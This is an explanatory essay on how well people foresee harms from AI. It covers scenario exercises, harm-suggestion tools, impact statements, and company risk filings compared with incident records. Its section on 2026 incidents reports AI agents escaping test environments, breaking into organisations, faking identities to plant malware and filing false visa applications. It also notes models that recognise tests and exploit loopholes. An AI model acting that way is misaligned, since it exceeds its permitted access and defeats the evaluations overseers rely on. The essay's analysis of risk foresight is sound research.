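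Officials write one detailed scenario a year. One specified a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Insurers estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would have to pay. The losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

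Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. They argue that the stories would be useful even if the estimates were poor, because people who imagine a disaster in detail may also think of ways to prevent it. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. The researchers concede that an AI disaster could be global and could set off other disasters, so its cost would be much harder to estimate than that of a bomb in one city.

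They also expect pricing to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible stories. The terrorism exercise, as they describe it, asks insurers how much an attack would cost, which says nothing about how likely it is. An earlier theoretical paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), *Dark Speculation*, adds the missing step by having underwriters estimate likelihood as well. In its simplest model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each disaster in it. The expected loss per year is therefore

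*r* × *z*,

where *r* is the average number of disasters a year and *z* is the average loss from each one.

Suppose underwriters agree that a certain AI disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year if they expect the disaster once in 100 years, but $10 million a year if they expect it once in 10,000 years. Without past cases, they have little basis for choosing between these frequencies, so the result still depends heavily on judgement.

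However, the paper's main point does not depend on an exact price. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past records leave out the imagined ones. Each new scenario moves a disaster out of the unimagined group, and the paper's mathematical model shows how this can improve estimates of the total risk. The model supports trying the method but does not test how well it works.

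The paper also recommends having people other than the writers assess the scenarios. A 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests why. They asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union for any reason, and another group to judge the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher estimate, although the second scenario cannot be more likely than the first. Detail makes a scenario easier to assess and prepare for, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is.

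### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can speed up several of these methods. *RiskLens* (2026) describes tools that invent examples of harm and others that look for documented ones. AHA!, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023), invents examples. It pairs each way a system might misbehave with each group of people it might affect, and writes a short story for each pair that leaves out the harm. Paid online workers and a language model then fill in the harm. For the welfare chatbot, one story might be about the chatbot wrongly denying a carer a benefit.

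The researchers examined 4,113 harms that AHA! produced for five uses of AI. Workers and the model together gave more varied examples than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI told interviewers that the tool had suggested harms they would not have thought of. Some also noted that users could end up reading through hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up. The study does not show how many of the harms would happen.

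BLIP, by Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to find and summarise undesirable consequences of technology in online articles. Across two studies, 15 computer science researchers listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or with an ordinary web search. These examples have the advantage of being reported from real life, although a harm from one technology may not arise with another.

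Farsight is a tool that developers use while writing instructions for a language model. According to *RiskLens*, it finds reports of AI incidents that resemble the developer's project and suggests uses, affected people and harms, all of which the developer can edit. *Farsight* (2024) describes a study of 42 people who build prototypes with AI. It reports that they were better at thinking of harms by themselves after using the tool and found it more useful than existing guides.

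The researchers also tried to judge the quality of the harms that participants suggested, which most such studies do not do. Three people rated each of the 895 different harms for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. The raters sometimes disagreed. For example, one participant suggested that a tool for summarising emails might leak information from other users' messages, and the raters scored its likelihood 3, 1 and 2. Such ratings can weed out absurd ideas, but they are still opinions about the future.

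RiskRAG, by Pooja Rao and colleagues (2025), draws on about 450,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, and 600 real incidents. The researchers found that only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and nearly all of those copied the text from a few others. In a study of 50 developers, participants preferred RiskRAG's risk reports to ordinary model cards. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media workers chose models more carefully when they used RiskRAG. The researchers measured preferences and decisions but did not check whether the listed risks later caused harm.

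Impact assessment forms may also help. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 students worked in teams, each filling in one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job applicants. The students answered questionnaires before and after. The forms changed how some of them saw the risks, but the study did not compare the harms they listed with those listed by students without a form.

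### Vivid stories for developers who see no problem

People who volunteer to test such tools probably already care about the subject, but many developers do not. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation that had templates and training for responsible AI, which staff largely ignored. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another team filled in the templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

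The researchers suspected that developers had heard too many stories about race, gender and famous failures, and thought that none of these applied to them. The researchers therefore built a system that writes unusual stories about a developer's own project. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Because only one employee uses the accessible lift, the system keeps delaying its maintenance, and the employee ends up trapped inside for hours.

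To produce such stories, a language model lists the people a project could affect, including unlikely ones, and pairs them with kinds of harm. It writes a story for each pair, then rewrites it to be more surprising. The system then groups similar stories, favours those from the smallest groups, adds concrete detail and picks the two most severe.

Twenty-nine practitioners tested the stories on their own projects, using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment guide. They all completed one section without stories. For the other section, some read vivid stories and the rest read plain stories of about the same length that a language model had written from a single instruction. The table gives the averages.

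| | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, first without stories and then with them | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first without stories and then with them | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the section with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, said at first that he did not really believe in responsible AI. After reading the vivid stories, he accepted that his model might work worse on code by people who do not write in English. The five participants already committed to responsible AI listed much the same harms with either kind of story.

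Every participant did the section without stories first, so practice may explain part of the change between sections. It doesn't easily explain the gap between vivid and plain stories, because both groups had the same practice. The result for time is weaker, since participants could ask for extra stories and one spent 31 minutes on five of them. Two months later, six people from the vivid group described changes they had made, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, but only nine of the 25 people the researchers contacted replied.

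Nahar and colleagues measured attention and variety, but not whether the harms were realistic. Their method slightly favors less realistic harms because it selects for surprise and severity. In a separate check, done mostly by a language model, 89% of the vivid stories were judged relevant to the project, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A team that used only vivid stories might prepare for the trapped employee and overlook the outdated database. Vivid stories seem most useful for persuading developers to start looking for harms, which they could then do with a more methodical analysis.

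### Why researchers seldom look

Academic researchers face different pressures from company staff. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities for *That's important, but* (2023). Nine of them worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so unless something required it, such as a grant application. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

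Inexperience does not explain this, because 18 of the 20 had already seen their own work have unintended consequences. One had released a demonstration, assuming that few people would try it. The public sent it more than a million hostile inputs, and the researcher spent nights repairing it.

Some participants thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would misuse an obscure prototype. Others relied on their university's ethics board. Do and colleagues point out that this was a mistake, because American rules require these boards to protect the people who take part in a study and bar the boards from considering the study's wider effects on society. Junior researchers often left the matter to their supervisors, while some professors assumed that students had learned about it in ethics courses.

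The participants also said that they did not know how to look for consequences and that universities reward quick publication. Better methods would help only with the first problem. The sample was small, and the interviews probably predate the release of ChatGPT, which made it much harder to think of language models as obscure. The interviews show what reasons researchers gave at the time, but not how common each reason is now.

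### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to make researchers look for harms in advance by requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The conference offered little guidance. About 9% of submissions left the statement out, and most of the rest had statements of around 100 words. In a small survey of researchers that year, most respondents said they had spent less than two hours on theirs.

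Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed 300 statements from the 1,899 accepted papers. Efficiency was the most common subject, appearing in 30% of them. Bias appeared in 24% and privacy in 19%, but jobs and misinformation in only about 6% each. These figures include benefits as well as harms. Some authors, for instance, mentioned the environment only to say their method would save energy.

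In 9% of the statements, authors said or implied that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. But another 10% described possible effects of theoretical work, such as better tools for protecting private information online. The conference may have encouraged authors to report no consequences, because it told them that for theoretical papers they could write "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and some copied the sentence.

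Before the conference, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read 35 of the papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. Some authors treated technical progress as a benefit in itself, or considered harm to companies but not to the people a system would judge. Others blamed future harm on careless engineers or malicious users. One paper asserted that if its method failed, it might confuse researchers but would not harm society. In better examples, authors admitted what they did not know or considered how a safeguard might itself cause trouble.

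Both studies describe what researchers wrote, so neither shows how many of the harms were real. But they suggest that the requirement came too late to change much. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements near the end of their projects, partly because the conference announced the rule when much of the work was already under way.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which it has since expanded. Authors now state whether their paper discusses harmful effects on society and, if they are releasing a model or data that people could easily misuse, what safeguards they have added. The conference rejects papers submitted without the checklist. But authors may answer "no" or "not applicable" with a short reason, so a researcher who thinks theoretical work harms nobody can still give that as the reason.

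## How well predictions of harm have matched events

People who build AI can produce long lists of possible harms, but researchers who study their methods have seldom checked whether those harms happened. The third premise of the argument for foresight is that people can identify enough of AI's harms in advance. Testing it requires comparing written predictions with the harms that later occurred.

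### What a fair test needs

A prediction counts only if someone recorded it in a dated document before the event, because people easily persuade themselves after a failure that they saw it coming.

The test also has to account for how specific a prediction was, because broader warnings are more likely to come true but less useful for preventing harm. Suppose a bank plans to let AI decide who gets a loan. One adviser warns that the system may treat some customers unfairly. Another warns that it will reject recent immigrants because they have no credit history. The system turns out to reject widows whose accounts were in their husbands' names. The first adviser was right and the second was wrong, but only the second warning gave the bank something to test.

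A fair test of predictions counts false alarms as well as hits. Suppose a system could have 100 different faults, and 10 of them appear in its first year. One analyst warned of 20 faults, and 6 of those appeared. She caught 60% of the faults that appeared, and 30% of her warnings came true. A test that counted only hits would rank her below an analyst who warned of all 100 faults and so caught all 10, even though only 10% of his warnings came true, which is no better than choosing at random.

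False alarms are hard to count because a successful warning can look like one. If an adviser warns a bank that its AI system could harm immigrants and the bank fixes the system, the harm doesn't occur, and the adviser seems to have worried for no reason.

### What developers warned about

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared developers' and researchers' warnings with real incidents. They collected nearly 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 64,000 cards had a section on risks, but in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template unfilled. After removing duplicates, they had 2,863 distinct risks.

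They compared these with the researchers' risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which by then numbered 967, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, and agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. To measure what developers emphasised, the researchers counted every mention of a risk, including repeats. The table combines two of the categories.

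| Kind of harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

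Developers wrote mostly about faults they could see in their own tests, such as a model that struggled with long texts. Those faults matter, since bias and system failures accounted for about half of the incidents. But malicious use and misinformation made up a larger share of the incidents than of the risks that developers or researchers described. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

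Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underrate such harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Some developers had come close to predicting them. One warned that a video-making model "outputs realistic faces". That is true of any model that could make a deepfake, but the warning does not identify who might get hurt or what to do about it. Other warnings were even vaguer, such as that a model "makes mistakes".

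These figures show what people emphasised, not how well they predicted harm. A researcher needs to list voice-cloning scams only once, however often criminals commit them, so a low share of the list does not prove that researchers overlooked fraud. Many of the incidents also happened before July 2024, when Rao's team collected the cards, so some developers may have been repeating news reports rather than making predictions. Still, a developer who used the typical model card to decide what to test would have spent too little time on misuse.

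### Whether generative AI caused harms nobody had listed

If people often failed to imagine whole kinds of harm, many of the kinds that later occurred should be missing from earlier lists. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps using reports of 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers read each report and recorded the harm, who suffered it and what went wrong.

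One group of researchers identified 41 kinds of harm, and all but one appeared in the earlier research they had reviewed. They call the new one "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI output floods a place intended for human work. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online.

The most common cause was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents. The researchers blamed only six incidents on a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. Most of the people harmed had not used the AI themselves. Some were executives whom fraudsters impersonated to steal from their companies.

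This is good evidence that the broad kinds of harm were known by 2025, but weaker evidence that people had predicted them, because some earlier lists drew on incidents that had already happened. The number six is also probably too low. Li and colleagues had only public reports, which rarely include what a company had considered before a release. A report on a voice-cloning fraud, for example, will describe the fraud but usually not whether anyone at the company had thought of it.

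### What companies told investors before an incident

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their important risks in regular filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings are public and dated, so anyone can see what a company had disclosed by a given day. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the most thorough comparison so far.

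The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, dating from 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company had filed both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into the 24 types of risk that MIT's repository now uses. In samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the models' labels closely matched those of a human coder.

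The researchers sorted each incident into one of four groups based on whether a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk, and whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| | Company had disclosed the risk before | Company had not disclosed it before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company disclosed it afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) | 944 (49.7%) |
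| **Company did not disclose it afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) | 957 (50.3%) |
| **Total** | 852 (44.8%) | 1,049 (55.2%) | 1,901 |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the largest groups. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Alphabet warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and no filing mentioned that type of risk.

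In 44.8% of incidents, a company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, which is the important figure for the third premise. In the 1,049 cases where the risk had been missing, companies added it after the incident in only 99, or 9% (top row). In seven other cases, companies stopped mentioning a risk, for instance after settling a lawsuit.

Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which AI breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which damage the supply of reliable information, democracy or the distribution of power. Both figures include risks that companies disclosed only afterwards. Counting only earlier disclosures is a fairer test of foresight and gives figures of 62% and 1%.

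A company that discloses many risks will match many incidents by luck. To check for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. If companies had disclosed all kinds of harm equally readily, they would have warned of about 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, so luck cannot explain the 1%.

The rate also varied widely between companies. Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had warned about crashes involving its driver-assistance features. Meta had done so for 41%. Among companies other than the eight with the most disclosed incidents, the figure was 17%.

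### How broader categories improve the score

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison using the repository's seven broad categories, and then again counting any mention of harm from AI as a match.

| What counted as a match | Disclosed before and after | Never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
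|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 types | 44% | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 categories | 52% | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 71% | 26% | 20% | 33% |

When harms are grouped into seven categories, companies seem to have warned about many more social system harms, even though their warnings are the same. This is because the misinformation category covers both a chatbot's wrong answer and the decline of a country's independent press, so a company that warned investors only about wrong answers gets credit for both.

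Fewer warnings match when they must describe the specific harm rather than only the type of risk. The researchers sampled 94 incidents involving a type of risk that a company had disclosed both before and after the incident, and used two language models to classify the earlier warnings. One model classified 46 of the warnings as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use. For example, before a Tesla on Autopilot hit five police officers, the company had written that its vehicles would probably be involved in fatal accidents. The model classified another 43 warnings as only general. Before Microsoft's Bing chatbot began making things up in long conversations, for instance, the company had told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The other five warnings were classified as not fitting the harm.

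If that sample is typical, a company had given a specific warning before only about 22% of the 1,901 incidents. The same filings can therefore be used to praise corporate foresight, by citing 71%, or to criticise it, by citing 22%. The lower figure is a better measure of whether the warnings could have helped anyone, since an engineer at Microsoft could do little with a warning that algorithms may be flawed.

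The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This improvement may only reflect longer lists of disclosed risks. The share of companies that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies seldom seem to have learned from their own incidents, because only 6% of the newly disclosed risks followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year.

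Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research finding that companies that warned investors about cyberattacks were more likely to suffer them. The link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies then included the warning whether or not they were especially exposed. The study of AI incidents cannot be used to check whether warnings about AI are becoming less predictive in the same way, because it starts from incidents and looks back for warnings, so it does not count warnings that no incident followed.

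### Why silence does not prove a lack of foresight

A company can foresee a harm and leave it out of its filings. American law requires it to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an injury to a few people may not matter to investors in a company worth trillions of dollars. Amazon had disclosed the type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Both companies have long experience with technology and probably foresaw more of these risks than they disclosed.

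Companies also keep some warnings private. Facebook's researchers warned about its 2018 news feed, but their warnings became public only when *The Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents. Fear of lawsuits can also stop staff from writing warnings down.

A sentence about a harm in a company's filing does not prove that anyone there thought about the harm, since a lawyer may have copied the sentence from a competitor's filing.

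The filings cannot show how often companies failed to foresee a type of harm. In 55% of incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of harm beforehand, but the true rate of failure could be lower if companies kept quiet about harms they expected, or higher if they copied warnings without thinking about them. The best evidence would be the impact assessments that companies write before a release, but companies usually keep those private. The filings also leave out companies not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

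Still, when a company doesn't disclose the harms it foresees, people outside it can't use those predictions to prepare. Even if Alphabet had privately foreseen that the Turkish news outlets would lose traffic, the outlets would have been no better able to prepare for the loss.

### What incident databases leave out

All of these comparisons use incident databases as the record of what happened. The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual figure was below 100 before 2022. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

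The two figures differ so much because human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's software collects incidents more broadly. A problem can therefore look larger or smaller depending on the database used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, a collection based in Britain, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

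A rising count of reported incidents also does not prove that AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people use it each year and journalists write about it more. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents English-language media and highly visible cases, so a failure in a small town in Bolivia is less likely to appear than one in California.

A more serious problem for a test of foresight is that news reports are better suited to sudden events than to gradual ones. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. If students who rely on chatbots gradually become worse at reasoning, there is no single event to report and no obvious victim to interview, so the harm may never be recorded as an incident. Li and colleagues expect the databases to miss gradual harms, including the loss of critical thinking and damage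 to the climate.

Even when the databases record a harm, they may record it late. The American health-care algorithm that predicted cost had been disadvantaging Black patients long before researchers published their findings in 2019. Among the incidents for which Allmendinger's team knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was typically 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days later.

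Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks researchers identified but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues think this is because these harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, not because researchers worry too much. They may be right, but people could use the same explanation to excuse any false alarm indefinitely. Researchers who predict a slow harm could avoid this problem by stating in advance which measurement they expect to change, such as students' scores on a reasoning test taken without AI, and by what date.

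The databases may also make people seem better at predicting harms than they are. Journalists recognise a story about a biased algorithm because they have read others like it, but they can more easily miss a harm that has no name yet. The harms nobody predicted are therefore probably the most likely to be missing from the databases.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Filings and model cards describe what could happen, but rarely how likely it is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries for probabilities in three survey rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could then revise their own answers.

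Each expert considered risks in their own field and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. The experts put only five risks above 10% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

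Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030, but it is possible to work out what they imply. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance and the other six at least 5%, the expected number that turn catastrophic is at least

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

If the risks were independent, the chance that none would cause a catastrophe is at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. But the risks are linked, because the same advance in AI could make several of them worse, so the chance of no catastrophe is higher than that. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the experts' estimates but would not refute them.

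The forecasts will be difficult to score even in 2030. The higher figures apply only if nobody adds new safeguards, so they cannot be tested if governments add some. The judges might also disagree about whether some events that count as catastrophes, such as a global collapse of democracy, have occurred.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate predictions. They point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

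Forecasters do have a record on a related subject, the speed of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had predicted events unusually well. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

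Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts about 0.84. These scores are very poor, though a single surprising event can give any forecaster a poor score.

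Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. People who forecast the near future well were no more optimistic or pessimistic about humanity's survival than those who forecast it poorly, so these results do not yet show whose fears are more reasonable.

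Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts in a later survey, which was also mainly about what AI can do. There is still little record of how well people forecast the harm AI causes. Mistakes about progress still matter for harm, because a company that expects models to lack a dangerous capability for another five years will put off the safeguards against it.

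### AI agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that some AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, had got out of test environments that were supposed to separate them from the outside world. Researchers had been warning about this type of event for years.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had breached Hugging Face (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar admission by the end of the month (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute disclosed further cases (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). One agent had faked identities to plant malicious software, and another had broken into a real website.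 The British evaluation involved agents powered by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

The warnings came well before the events. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a paper on how people might confine a powerful AI and how it might get out. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had been given a faulty hacking exercise and used a mistake in the set-up to reach part of the testing system it was not meant to use. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 rated dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks and an AI's ability to spread copies of itself, among the most severe risks.

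The experts deserve only modest credit for this match, because their category is so broad that it also covers political manipulation and weapons design. OpenAI's 2024 report came much closer. It described the same kind of behaviour in the same kind of test, at one of the companies later involved, although the model in that report had not broken into another organisation.

Developers had also acted on the general warning by using a closed test environment as a precaution, but that control failed. A more useful prediction would have been that a particular environment was less secure than its designers believed. Developers could have found this out by having someone attack the environment before they put a capable agent inside, whereas longer lists of possible harms would not have helped much.

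Unintended actions during tests continued after the publicity. Anthropic's models submitted 19 of their false visa applications in August, after both companies had made their disclosures. Anthropic has since cut off its internal evaluations from the live web.

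## Whether to act before a harm has been shown

A correct prediction of harm does not settle what to do about it. Researchers warned for years that AI agents might escape their test environments, but a ban on testing such agents would have stopped people from learning how they behave. The fourth premise of the argument for foresight is that acting on an identified harm is better than waiting for it to happen.

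The history of medicines supports both sides. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety weak and kept asking for more. She worried first about nerve damage and later about safety in pregnancy. By the time its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad but in very few in the United States. The same caution also delays drugs that work, and some patients die waiting for them. Those deaths attract little attention because nobody can say which patients the drug would have saved.

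### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to control a technology at the right time. While the technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

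Lead in petrol was one of his examples. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed the fuel, and oil companies built refineries to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The dilemma in this case was partly ignorance and partly a dispute about how much evidence should be enough. At a conference the US Surgeon General held on the new fuel in 1925, several doctors and scientists warned that it could slowly poison the public. The industry replied that nobody had shown this, and its scientists kept saying so for decades.

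AI may be becoming similarly hard to change. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A firm that has dismissed its translators cannot immediately go back to human translation, even if it learns that the AI makes dangerous mistakes in medical leaflets.

Collingridge thought people would always have to make decisions about a technology before they understood its effects. He did not want society to forbid the technology in the meantime, but to prefer decisions that it could correct. This means looking for signs of error, keeping other options open, choosing systems that are easy to control, and limiting the damage that mistakes can do. A hospital that buys AI to read scans could sign a short contract and have its radiologists read some scans without help, so that they keep their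 skills. Both measures would use up part of the saving that made the AI attractive, but they would let the hospital change its mind.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How far people can plan for a harm depends on what they know about it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Later writers, including Collingridge, added ignorance, where people do not know what could happen.

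A bank that uses AI to decide on loans may face measurable, uncertain and unforeseen harms at once. Its records might show that the system wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants, so the bank can compare the cost of those refusals with the cost of a better system. The bank may also know that criminals could learn to deceive the system with forged documents, but have no idea how often they will succeed. It would then do better to choose safeguards that work tolerably well whether fraud is rare or common. The system may also have faults of a kind nobody has thought of, as models trained on insecure code did before 2025. The bank cannot write a rule against such a fault, but it can limit how much the system may lend without a person's approval.

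Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, concludes that regulators are using the wrong tools for generative AI. She argues that risk management, which assumes that people know the possible outcomes, cannot prevent harms that nobody could foresee. She thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance.

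Her argument is sound for true ignorance, but it applies to less of AI than she suggests. When researchers compared hundreds of incidents involving generative AI with earlier lists of risks, they found only one kind of harm missing from the lists. Insurance has the same problem, because insurers need some idea of how likely a loss is before they can set a price. It also works only for losses that money can compensate.

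### The evidence dilemma

Governments that met at a summit in Britain in 2023 requested the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the most capable AI systems. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

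Early rules can become hard to change, as technologies do in Collingridge's dilemma. Companies hire staff to comply with a rule, consultants sell advice about it, and legislators seldom have time to revisit it. The AI conference NeurIPS could replace its impact statements with a checklist after one year because a small committee ran the process, but a parliament could rarely replace a law that quickly.

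The pace of change makes it even harder to choose when to act. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an early update to the first edition because a yearly report could not keep up. Waiting may not bring better evidence. According to the 2026 edition, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are in a test or exploit loopholes in it. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until people are using the model.

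Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but one of their examples shows that governments and companies have options between banning a model and doing nothing. In 2025, several companies tested their new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. This was a precaution, since nobody had shown that the models would cause harm, but people could still use them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly advises public bodies neither to wait passively for certainty nor to let political pressure rush them into buying AI. It also advises them to revise their controls as they learn, since nobody knows which forecast of progress up to 2030 is right.

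### Weak and strong precaution

Many environmental agreements include a precautionary principle, but how much it demands varies greatly. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the kind of excuse for delay that the lead industry used, but it does not oblige anyone to act.

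The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) sets a much stronger rule, that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harmful effects. Applied to AI, it would forbid almost every large model, because nobody fully understands what any of them might do.

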